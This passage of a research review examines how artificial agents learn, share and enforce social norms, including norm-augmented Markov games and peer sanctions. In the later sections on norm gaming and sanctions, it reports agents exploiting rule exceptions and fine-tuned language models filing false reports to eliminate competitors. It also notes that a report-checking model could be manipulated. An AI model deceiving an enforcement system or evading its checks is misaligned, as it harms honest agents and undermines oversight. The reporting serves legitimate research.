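Now suppose there is no exception, and a cleaner can reach the river in time only by crossing an orchard. She will break a rule whatever she does, and knowing that both options are violations doesn't help her choose. Scheutz and an earlier collaborator therefore gave each rule a weight and had the agent minimise the total weight of the rules it broke. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) do much the same in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, and also identify conditions under which existing optimisation software can find the best decision.

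Explicit rules, like a norm bias, need numbers to resolve conflicts. If missing the deadline has a weight of 3 and trespassing has a weight of 2, the cleaner trespasses, as it would under a norm bias with penalties of 3 and 2.

Scheutz and Little argue that rules still have an advantage, because an agent with explicit rules can identify which two rules conflicted and explain its choice. They say an agent with only a learned reward can't represent a conflict, only a choice between actions. This seems right if the reward is a single total. But Ho and colleagues' norm bias is a sum with a separate weight for each feature, so an agent could report that it accepted a loss of 2 to avoid a loss of 3. Recovering those weights from behaviour is harder, because behaviour often reveals only the total.

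### Learning from other shoppers

Arnold and colleagues more broadly criticize the idea that machines could learn ethics by inverse reinforcement learning. They describe a simulated shop where an agent has $50 and can buy a trinket that costs $30 but is worth $60 to it. The agent can also steal the trinket, with a penalty of 100 if it gets caught.

Buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30. If q is the chance of getting caught, and a thief who gets caught still benefits from the trinket, stealing is worth 60 − 100q. An agent that cares only about these rewards will steal if q is below 0.3, and another agent that learns from its behaviour will learn to steal too.

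Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that any method of learning morality by observation has this problem. They object that inferred rewards are hard to correct afterwards, for example by talking to the agent. They also doubt that copying good behaviour would be enough. A learner might join queues correctly but be unable to say why it is standing there when asked. "I want a ticket" and "this is how a line works" are both good answers, but the second requires some grasp of the norm.

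Explicit rules also cover situations that nobody has demonstrated. For instance, a learner may never see anyone stab another person, and it shouldn't have to find out by experiment that stabbing is wrong.

Scheutz and Little tried to combine these advantages with learning from behaviour. Their learner observes agents who follow the norms. If they all take the same action in some state, it treats that action as obligatory, and if they take different actions, it treats each as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden until it observes evidence to the contrary. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

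They tested this in a simulated supermarket whose norms included bans on shoplifting, bumping into people and blocking the exit. In the simplest task, the learner had to fetch a basket. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 locations where it had to make a decision. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary Q-learner needed about 1,500 episodes to perform well. On a full shopping trip, an ordinary Q-learner could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training.

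The learner's speed isn't surprising, since it only had to choose among actions that had already worked for a trained agent. Most of its 278 "obligations" are directions for walking to the baskets rather than social norms, and Scheutz and Little accept that an action may look obligatory only because it is the best one. The learner would have no permitted action if a random event pushed it into a location that no demonstrator had visited.

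The demonstrators also complicate the case against rewards. For the basket task, Scheutz and Little created them by training a Q-learner with a penalty of 50 for every violation. Separate monitors detected the violations, including those that depend on history, such as leaving a cart unattended for too long. The learner therefore extracted its rules from agents that had learned to behave well through a penalty in their reward.

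*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz) argues that inferring norms can work even when the observed agent acts strictly on a reward function. This is useful for predicting the agent, but it also means that a rule may accurately describe someone's behaviour without producing it.

### Degrees and motives

A yes-or-no test treats a cleaner who is one step late the same as one who never turns up. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that people can fulfil some norms to a greater or lesser degree. In their example, kindness to children ranges from helping a child who has fallen over to finding homes for hundreds of refugee families.

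A set of rules can approximate degrees of violation by using several thresholds. Oldenburg and Tan's candidate rules include separate obligations to clean the river when its pollution exceeds each 5% step from 30% to 60%. If each rule had its own penalty, a cleaner who let the river reach 52% would break five rules, while one who let it reach 33% would break only one. A norm bias can represent these degrees with a single feature for the level of pollution.

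Rules can also miss the point of a norm. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, concede that the spirit of a norm "often eludes rigid interpretation", and say that logic-based methods are among those that have not dealt with this. Agents can also exploit a rule's exceptions. If anyone who looks like a cleaner is allowed to cross the orchards, an agent in a hurry could dress as a cleaner. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this kind of gaming "norm avoidance", and examines cases where an agent itself creates the situation in which a norm no longer applies.

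The most basic limitation of explicit rules is that a rule doesn't give anyone a reason to follow it. A visitor may know that locals never cross a certain lawn and still cross it. Arnold and colleagues propose that agents maximise reward only among the actions that satisfy the norms as far as possible. This builds the motive into the agent's design and works much like a ban. The motive could instead come from sanctions by other people or a penalty in the agent's own reward.

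### Norm-augmented Markov games

Oldenburg and Tan take the last option. Their *norm-augmented Markov game* is an ordinary Markov game with three additions: a set of possible rules, each agent's beliefs about which ones are in force, and a penalty in each agent's reward for breaking them.

Write ν (nu) for a rule and ν(h) for its verdict on the agent's history h, which is 0 for compliance and 1 for violation. Agent i's reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action aᵢ is then:

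R′ᵢ(h) = Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′) − Σ_N Pᵢ(N | h) Σ_{ν∈N} Cᵢ(ν)ν(h)

Rᵢ is the agent's private reward. N is a possible set of rules, and Pᵢ(N | h) is the probability the agent assigns, given what it has seen, to that set being the one in force. Cᵢ(ν) is the agent's penalty for breaking rule ν. The agent gets its private reward minus the expected penalty for the rules it is breaking. If it is 80% sure that a rule with a penalty of 5 is in force, and sure that no other rule applies, breaking that rule subtracts 4 from its reward.

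The costs have a subscript, but the rules don't, because everyone is subject to the same ones. A conscientious agent might have a cost of 5 and an indifferent one a cost of 0, but they could still agree on what the rule is and whether a third agent has broken it. In Ho and colleagues' model, by contrast, R_norm contains both the content of the norm and how much it matters, so agents who share the content must also give it the same weight.

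In Oldenburg and Tan's model, an agent that believes in a rule also believes that agents as a group comply with it at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, where ε is a small allowance for violations. If the agent sees many violations, its belief in the rule falls, and so does the reward it expects to lose by breaking the rule.

The expected cost therefore behaves like a conditional norm bias, even though Cᵢ is fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 3 for breaking a rule against defecting, an agent whose belief in the rule is above 2/3 has an expected cost above 2, so cooperating is its best response to either action. If its belief is below 1/3, the expected cost is below 1 and the agent defects whatever the other player does. The agent doesn't need to believe that others think it ought to cooperate, so the model includes Bicchieri's empirical expectations but not her normative ones.

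Once agents agree on a set of rules, large enough penalties for breaking them will keep the set stable, as a large enough norm bias would. Reaching agreement is difficult. Each agent considers how likely the others' actions would be if a given rule were in force, then uses Bayes' theorem to update its belief that the rule is in force. To keep this manageable, agents assume everyone else already knows the rules, and they update their belief in each rule separately.

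The simulated agents follow the reward equation only roughly. Some ignore a rule until they are at least 95% sure of it and then treat it as certain. Others randomly draw a set of rules to follow, favouring more credible rules, and draw again after a fixed number of steps. Taking an apple adds 1 to an agent's reward and breaking a prohibition subtracts 1. Under the equation, an agent who is 90% sure that it mustn't take a neighbour's apple should still take it, because the reward of 1 exceeds the expected penalty of 0.9. An agent with the 95% threshold also takes the apple, but it does so because it ignores the rule.

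As a further simplification, an agent stops planning for apples when an obligation is triggered and pursues the required goal, for which it gets a reward of 1. It still avoids breaking prohibitions on the way. The equation allows agents to trade obligations against private reward, but these agents don't weigh an obligation against the apples they could be eating.

### Learning five rules out of 68

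In the first experiment, a newcomer spent 300 steps with three agents who were certain of five rules (two prohibitions and three obligations). The newcomer considered 68 possible rules, 31 of them prohibitions, and gave each a starting probability of 5%. Oldenburg and Tan ran every condition 13 times.

A rule counted as learned if the newcomer's belief in it reached 95%. *Recall* is the share of the five real rules that the newcomer learned, and *precision* is the share of the rules it learned that were real.

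| Steps | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| **75** | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| **150** | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| **225** | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| **300** | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the newcomer had typically learned about four of the five rules. But its precision was only 0.32, so it had accepted around 13 rules in total, about nine of them false. As it observed more, it found more of the real rules but also accepted more false ones.

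Some of the false rules were harmless. An agent that must clean the river at 30% loses nothing by also believing it must at 40%. The newcomer judged each rule separately, so it didn't account for the fact that one rule already explained the evidence for the other.

Other rules came from coincidences in what the newcomer had seen. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was that dirty. If it did get that dirty, a cleaner who believed this would have to break one rule to obey another. An inferred norm bias can include such mistakes too, but they are easier to spot in written rules.

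The newcomer had the opposite problem with an obligation for farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average belief in this rule was only 0.4, because it took these failures as evidence against the rule.

Oldenburg and Tan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that agents need when they learn norms by trial and error. But the newcomer saw everything the others did, had a reasonably accurate model of how the world worked, and chose from a list that included every correct answer.

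With all five rules in force, the agents collected more total reward and far fewer apple fields dried up than with no rules. Most of the benefit seemed to come from the cleaning obligations. The prohibition on picking apples where few were left had little effect, possibly because saving apples for later meant that agents ate fewer now.

### Passing rules on and inventing new ones

In another experiment, new agents with almost no belief in any rule replaced agents that died. The population had six agents at a time, two in each of three roles, and only three of the original six knew the rules.

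The group retained the prohibition on taking too many apples even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but largely forgot the obligations even when agents lived for 600. A newcomer could learn a prohibition from all five of the other agents, but could learn its own role's duties only from the one other agent with that role.

The way agents handled uncertainty probably made this worse. They drew a new set of rules every ten steps, and if an obligation wasn't in the new set, they abandoned the task. An agent that is 80% sure of an obligation has only a 64% chance of drawing it twice in a row. Each abandoned task gave the other agents less evidence that the obligation existed. Agents that kept their commitments might have passed the obligations on, so the loss may not be a general weakness of explicit obligations.

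Finally, Oldenburg and Tan put together three agents who had no established rules to learn. The agents tried out rules they thought might exist, observed one another and gradually came to agree, without any sanctions. In about 8 of the 13 runs, a useful rule emerged that agents in one role had to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. But "don't move when the river is more than 55% polluted" emerged just as often, and "don't move while facing east" emerged in about 6 runs.

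Many of the rules that emerged served no function. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to agents' aversion to breaking any rule they believe in, which can sustain a pointless rule as easily as a useful one. They expect better rules from agents that are more strategic about which ones they follow. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) reports a similar problem when agents infer rules from medical data. It adds an outside check, called "practice verification", because a useless rule could do harm in a hospital.

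### Rules in recent systems

Reinforcement learning has become a popular way to design moral agents, as *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* observes, but several recent systems add explicit rules to it. The 2026 dissertation *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes some of them. In one, a separate component checks each new situation against written norms, and the learner prioritizes avoiding violations over earning reward. In another, the system converts judges' verdict on the agent's conduct into a number and adds it to the reward.

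The dissertation's system has several advisers that represent different people with a stake in what the agent does. The advisers argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and their conclusion guides the agent's learning. People can then see why the agent treated a norm as binding. But someone has to write the norms in a structured form, and finding all the reasons for exceptions is even harder. The dissertation includes an algorithm meant to extract those reasons from data.

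In 2024, Oldenburg and Tan suggested that a language model could store a norm as an ordinary sentence instead of in formal notation, and judge whether conduct complies with it. The newcomers in *NormGym* already keep their norms as written statements, but Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at following a correct statement than at writing one. Claude Opus 5 invented many rules, which resemble the false ones that Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer accepted.

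Engesser and Ciabattoni keep to formal logic but extend it so that norms can depend on what agents believe, including what they believe about norms. Their logic can directly express the rule "Clean up after your dog if you believe that others do", whereas Ho and colleagues' formula can't unless the state includes beliefs. The logic also separates the best decision given what an agent believes from the best decision given the facts. Suppose a dog owner doesn't clean up and wrongly thinks that nobody else does. The rule doesn't apply to her, because it depends on her belief. If it depended instead on whether others really do clean up, she would be breaking it without knowing.

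Like Morsky and Akçay's descriptions of what others will do, however, beliefs in this logic don't come in degrees.

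## When the bias is not shared by all

Ho and colleagues' model gives every agent the same norm bias, but Gächter and colleagues' participants differed in whether and when they would wait at the red light.

### Some agents lack the bias

Suppose 60% of a large population has a conditional norm bias and the other 40% always defects. Players are paired at random for one round of the prisoner's dilemma and can't tell which kind of partner they have. If everyone with the bias cooperates, a player's partner cooperates with probability 0.6. A player with the bias gets a higher expected reward from cooperating only if this probability is above 1/(d − 1), where d is the penalty for exploiting a cooperator.

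| Cost of exploiting a cooperator | Probability needed | Reward from cooperating | Reward from defecting | What players with the bias do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | Cooperate |
| **2.5** | 0.667 | 1.8 | 1.9 | Defect |

When d is 2.5, everyone defects and gets 1. The players with the bias would each have got 1.8 if they had all cooperated even though the others defected.

Even when d is 3 and players know the proportions, a player with the bias must also expect enough of the others who have it to cooperate. If a share x of them do, her partner cooperates with probability 0.6x, which is above one half only if x is above 5/6. If the whole population had the bias, x would only need to be above one half.

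The bias can also vary in strength. Suppose a population has five groups of equal size. One always defects, and the others have conditional biases of strength 2.2, 2.5, 3 and 5.

| Cost of exploiting a cooperator | Probability needed | Share cooperating before this group stops |
|---|---|---|
| **2.2** | 0.833 | 80% |
| **2.5** | 0.667 | 60% |
| **3** | 0.5 | 40% |
| **5** | 0.25 | 20% |

A norm can collapse completely because a fifth of the population lacks it. If all four groups with a bias start by cooperating, 80% of partners cooperate. That is too few for the group with a cost of 2.2, which stops. That leaves 60%, which is too few for the next group, and so on until everyone defects. If the defecting group also had a bias, with a cost of 5, all five groups could keep cooperating.

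A large unconditional bias prevents this collapse. Someone who loses more than 2 in reward whenever she defects will cooperate with everybody, so defectors can exploit her. If 60% of the population has such a bias, its members average 1.8 in private reward and defectors average 3.4.

These calculations assume that partners meet at random. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), agents choose their partners. In each of 30,000 episodes, each of the 16 agents saw everyone's last move and picked a partner for one round of a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs matched those in the version above, except that exploiting a cooperator earned 4 instead of 5.

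There were nine types of agent. Selfish agents learned from the game's payoffs, and each other type had its own moral reward. Utilitarian agents got the two players' combined payoff, kind agents got a reward for cooperating with anyone, and equality-seekers got more when the payoffs were closer together. Four antisocial types had the opposite aims. The type closest to a conditional norm bias, which Tennant and colleagues call deontological, lost 5 whenever it defected against an agent whose last move was to cooperate. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

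When most agents were deontological, the deontological agents learned to cooperate almost all the time. But cooperation in the whole population settled at about 60%, compared with about 70% when most agents were utilitarian or kind. The deontological agents tended to choose partners who defected and exploited them. Across the experiment, deontological agents earned less from the game than any other type.

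They chose defectors because an agent can break this norm only with a partner who has just cooperated. Agents also acted at random 5% of the time, so an agent that had learned to cooperate would still defect by accident in about 2.5% of games. These accidents led to an average penalty of 5 × 0.025 = 0.125 per game with a cooperative partner, but no penalty with a defector.

This result depends on the moral reward replacing the game's payoff, whereas in Ho and colleagues' formula it is added to the payoff. If the agents had received both, a game with a reliable cooperator would have been worth about 2.9 to a deontological agent, and a game with a reliable defector no more than 1, so the agent would have had a strong reason to choose the cooperator. The experiment is therefore a better guide to agents that care only about a norm than to agents with a norm bias.

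Selfish agents mostly defected, but when most of the population was equality-seeking, the selfish agent cooperated nearly 40% of the time. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality-seekers, who also cooperated about 40% of the time. The equality-seekers may have had this effect because they get their full reward whenever both players do the same thing, which gives them a reason to match their partners. A selfish agent gains less by defecting against a partner that matches it than against one that always cooperates.

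Every population contained all nine types, so the experiment doesn't show how much better a group would do if all its members had the same moral reward.

### Agents with different biases

A population with no defectors can still do badly if its members have different norms. Two drivers will crash if one has a strong norm bias for keeping right and the other for keeping left. Neither side of the road is better, so they would probably have agreed on one if they could have talked beforehand. Disagreements are harder to settle when each norm benefits a different person.

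Stastny, Riché and colleagues study these cases, which they call *bargaining problems*, in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). In a bargaining problem, the players disagree about which of several *Pareto-optimal* equilibria they prefer. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse.

Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together. The first prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky, and both get nothing if they go to different concerts. Bach is worth 4 to the first friend and 1 to the second, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. They could also toss a coin to decide.

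| | Both hear Bach | Both hear Stravinsky | They toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected rewards** | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 |
| **Total** | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| **Smaller reward** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Product of the rewards** | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

Bach gives the highest total, Stravinsky is best for whoever gets less, and the coin gives the highest product, a standard criterion in bargaining theory. Each of these criteria is a *welfare function*, a formula that ranks outcomes for a group. All three are impartial, since their rankings would not change if the friends swapped places. Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where people separately train agents on welfare functions that recommend different outcomes.

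A strong norm bias can make such a disagreement worse. Suppose the first friend believes in maximising the total and gets a bonus of 3 for choosing Bach, while the second believes in helping whoever gets less and gets a bonus of 3 for choosing Stravinsky. Each gets at least 3 from following their own norm, while switching would give the first friend at most 2 and the second at most 1. They therefore go to different concerts and get no private reward. Without the bonuses, either would have joined the other rather than go alone.

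Stastny and colleagues tested learning agents in four games. Two of them, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are bargaining problems. One is a repeated version of the concert game. In the other, players collect coins on a grid, and they can pick up some of the coins only together. Always picking up the shared coins gives the highest total but benefits one player more, so a fairer arrangement sometimes lets the other player take a coin alone.

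In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents typically cooperated even if they had trained separately. In the bargaining problems, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. Some agents used a version of tit-for-tat that punishes defection, and in the coin game they sometimes mistook a partner with a different idea of fairness for a defector and punished it.

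To address this, Stastny and colleagues gave some agents a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If such an agent notices its partner following a different welfare function, it picks again from its own set. It punishes its partner only for behaviour it recognises as defection. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common.

However, a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If one friend would accept either concert and the other insists on a favourite, they will go to the favourite. Suppose two flexible friends are equally likely to settle on either concert. Ignoring the time they take to settle, their average rewards are:

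| | Second friend is flexible | Second friend insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First friend is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First friend insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken, so the disagreement about concerts has become a disagreement about who should be flexible. Stastny and colleagues allow for higher-order norms about how to settle disagreements, but people can disagree about those too.

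The experiments also made agreement easier than it might be in practice. The agents knew each other's private rewards, and the researchers chose the list of welfare functions in advance.

### A bias that people wrongly think is shared

People can also be wrong about which norms others care about. *Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when people wrongly believe that their private views differ from everyone else's. Suppose everyone in an office stays until seven each evening. Almost all of them think this is pointless, but each assumes that the others approve and would think badly of anyone who left at five.

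A utility function by the economist George Akerlof, which *Modelling social norms* describes, helps to explain how this can happen. Let x be 1 if a person follows the norm and 0 if she breaks it, and let y be 1 if she believes in the norm and 0 if she doesn't. The share of people who believe in it is ȳ. Her utility is then:

u(x) = A₀π(x) − A₁(1 − x)y − A₂(1 − x)ȳ

The first term is her private reward. The second is her discomfort at breaking a norm she believes in, which works like an unconditional norm bias. The third is the damage to her reputation, which increases with the number of believers. The constants A₀, A₁ and A₂ weight the three terms.

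Suppose staying late lowers each worker's reward by 3, A₁ is 2 and A₂ is 5. A worker who believes in the norm stays if ȳ is above 0.2, while one who doesn't believe in it stays only if ȳ is above 0.6. If 70% of the office believes in the norm and stays late, the other 30% will stay too, despite disagreeing. This is called *preference falsification*, and it doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. Akerlof's model shows how a norm that lowers people's private reward can persist because breaking it damages their reputation.

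Now suppose only 10% believe in staying late. If everybody knew this, they would all leave at five, including the believers. But people have to act on their own estimate of ȳ, and if they all think it is 80%, they will all stay.

The mistake can last because staying late looks like approval. A worker who sees her colleagues at their desks at half past six may conclude that they believe in the norm, but people in this office stay whether they believe in it or not. She should doubt this conclusion, since she stays without believing in the norm herself.

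The workers in this office correctly expect their colleagues to stay late, but their normative expectation is wrong. Someone who used Ho and colleagues' model to explain the behaviour might infer that all the workers had a norm bias for staying late, and would perfectly predict what they did for as long as the workers' mistake lasted.

Correcting people's beliefs about what others approve of can change a norm. If the office ran an anonymous survey and everyone trusted the result, they could all start leaving at five the next day. Change could also begin with a few people who leave early for their own reasons. If this lowered everyone's estimate of support from 80% to just below 60%, all the workers who didn't believe in staying late would immediately start leaving early too. The others would then probably lower their estimates further. According to *Modelling social norms*, norms can change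 quickly through tipping points like this.

In *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, Gavrilets (2021) models how people's behaviour, their own attitudes and their beliefs about others change together. He predicts that a group's long-run averages depend mostly on the balance between material payoffs and the values an outside authority promotes. So in the office, a manager who praised people for staying late might help the norm survive even if its drawbacks were obvious.

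### Sanctions by fellow agents

Sanctions can make agents follow a norm they don't care about. A designer can build an outside regulator to issue fines, but agents need a reason to punish one another, because punishing usually takes effort or risks retaliation. A pooled norm bias gives them that reason, while a bias that covers only their own conduct does not.

Punishment can support bad norms. In experiments called *public goods games*, participants decide how much to contribute to a group fund, and contributions usually benefit the group at the contributor's expense. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) changed the payoffs so that contributions harmed both the contributor and the group. Participants contributed more when they could punish one another, which left the group worse off.

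Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, studied how groups of artificial agents could develop norms through punishment. An agent could punish another within range by hitting it with a beam. If it had the chance but didn't, that counted as approval. Every agent received a record of each opportunity to punish, including what the potential punisher had seen and whether it punished. They didn't have access to one another's rewards or policies.

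Each agent trained a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would approve or disapprove of a behaviour. The agents also had a built-in motivation to punish whatever the group disapproved of. So if a few agents happened to punish the same behaviour early on, the others learned to disapprove of it and punished it too, which gave everyone a reason to avoid it. In two games where agents had to work together but could free-ride, these groups developed norms that reduced free-riding and increased the average reward.

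These agents shared a motivation to enforce the group's norms and learned what those norms were by watching one another, so unlike Ho and colleagues' agents, they didn't need to start with a preference about any particular conduct. Norms could plausibly become shared this way, but bad norms could spread too, and Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting norms needn't be beneficial. Learning this way might even cause pluralistic ignorance. The classifier learns from who punishes whom, so if agents punish only because they think the group wants them to, others will still take the punishment as evidence of disapproval.

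Norms that seem pointless may still have a use. Many societies have rules about hairstyles or about whether men may wear skirts. Breaking these rules has no material effect apart from other people's reactions. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) found that adding such a "silly rule" could benefit a population of learning agents. The agents had to learn from experience how to comply with norms and enforce them. The silly rule gave them more practice, which made them better at enforcing the rules that mattered.

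This benefit depends on agents needing the practice. A silly rule would presumably burden agents that already knew how to enforce norms without helping them much. Oldenburg and Tan's agents sometimes agreed not to move while facing east. That rule might also have burdened them without helping much, because their rule against picking fruit from other agents' territory didn't depend on anyone learning to punish.

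The agents in these experiments started with no knowledge of the world, whereas language models already know a lot about norms, including how to abuse them. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had language models compete as marketers on social media, as chatbot services or as fishing companies on the same lake. The researchers told the agents the norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and let them report one another for violations. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing from then on.

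In each simulation, half the agents were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents were models fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. Others were prompted to win at all costs, and some of those prompts also suggested misusing the reporting system.

At first, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. The fine-tuned bad agents broke more norms than the good ones, and they also filed false reports to get rid of competitors, which nobody had trained them to do. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, however, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because overfishing by others also hurt the bad agents, so they had a selfish reason to report it.

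Ye and Steinhardt then tried several improvements. One was to have a small language model check each report. Another was to remove any agent whose report failed the check. A third was to keep a reputation score for each agent, based on v valid and f false reports:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. The platform checks an agent only when the combined scores of those who have reported it reach 2/3, so it eventually ignores unreliable reporters. But an agent with 10 valid and 20 false reports would still have a score of 12/33, or about 0.36. The final version therefore makes each false report count for more than the last:

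(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, the same agent's score falls to about 0.02.

The next table shows how well each method distinguished good agents from fine-tuned bad ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove anyone reported** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| **Check every report** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
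| **Also remove reporters who fail the check** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| **Use reputation** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| **Use reputation with growing penalties** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing unsuccessful reporters did worse than chance in the chatbot simulation because it also punished good agents for honest mistakes. But it worked best when the bad agents had explicit prompts to abuse the system, since they then filed many false reports. The version with growing penalties was the most consistent, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent.

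The norms were in the agents' prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that sanctions give agents a norm bias. Removing agents can still help the rest to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma with a conditional cost of 2.5, 60% of the population had the bias, but they would cooperate only if that share was above 66.7%. Removing just over a quarter of the agents without the bias would be enough, provided that everyone with it stayed. If a system removed agents with and without the bias at the same rate, the share would remain at 60% and nobody would cooperate.

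Ye and Steinhardt's better methods also rely on something outside the group to check reports. They acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could try to manipulate the model that does the checking.

### How a norm bias could spread

People *internalise* a norm when following it becomes an end in itself. A norm bias represents this. It is hard to see how the ability to internalise norms could have evolved if it made people easy to exploit. In a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma, those who cooperate with everyone always get less private reward than defectors. If people with more private reward have more children, or if others copy them, the bias should disappear.

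Punishment can change this. Suppose people with the bias also punish anyone who defects against them, which lowers the punisher's reward by 1 and the defector's by 5. The table shows the average private rewards.

| | 10% have the bias | 60% have the bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators who don't punish** | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| **Defectors who go unpunished** | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| **Cooperators who punish** | −0.6 | 1.4 |
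| **Defectors who get punished** | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With these numbers, punishers do better than defectors once they make up more than 40% of the population. Above that level, even someone without the bias earns the most by cooperating, whatever others without it do. Everyone can therefore comply with a norm that fewer than half the population cares about. But punishers do very badly when they are rare, so this calculation doesn't explain how they could become common. They might begin to spread in a small group where they happen to be a majority.

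*Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) studied the problem with a more detailed simulation. Individuals decided whether to take part in collective actions and whether to punish free riders. Each tried to maximise a utility function in which norms initially had no weight but could gain weight if the ability to internalise them evolved.

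This ability evolved under a wide range of conditions, and cooperation became what Gavrilets and Richerson call "instinctive". The ability evolved much more easily, and affected behaviour more, when groups promoted punishing free riders. Promoting participation alone was not effective. This fits the table, where a norm of cooperating without punishing leaves defectors better off however many people follow it.

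*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* extends this model to groups of 16 people who may differ in how they respond to norms. As its title suggests, it explores whether the ability to internalise norms could have developed from conformity, a tendency to copy others that may have evolved for different reasons. That could help explain how a norm bias gets started, because people who conform can follow a norm without caring about it.

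In a statement from NIMBioS, a US institute for mathematical biology, Gavrilets said that the models could help explain why institutions often fail when one country borrows them from another. They may fail because they rely on norms that people in the original country have internalised but people in the new country haven't.

Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations usually produced populations whose members differed in norm bias. Intermediate levels of internalisation were the most common, but some populations also had a few "oversocialized" individuals who would make extreme sacrifices for the group and a few "undersocialized" ones whom norms didn't affect. Gächter and colleagues found many more people at the extremes, since over half of their participants said they would either always or never wait at the red light. These results needn't conflict, because someone with an intermediate norm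 bias might always wait if waiting cost little and never if it cost a lot.
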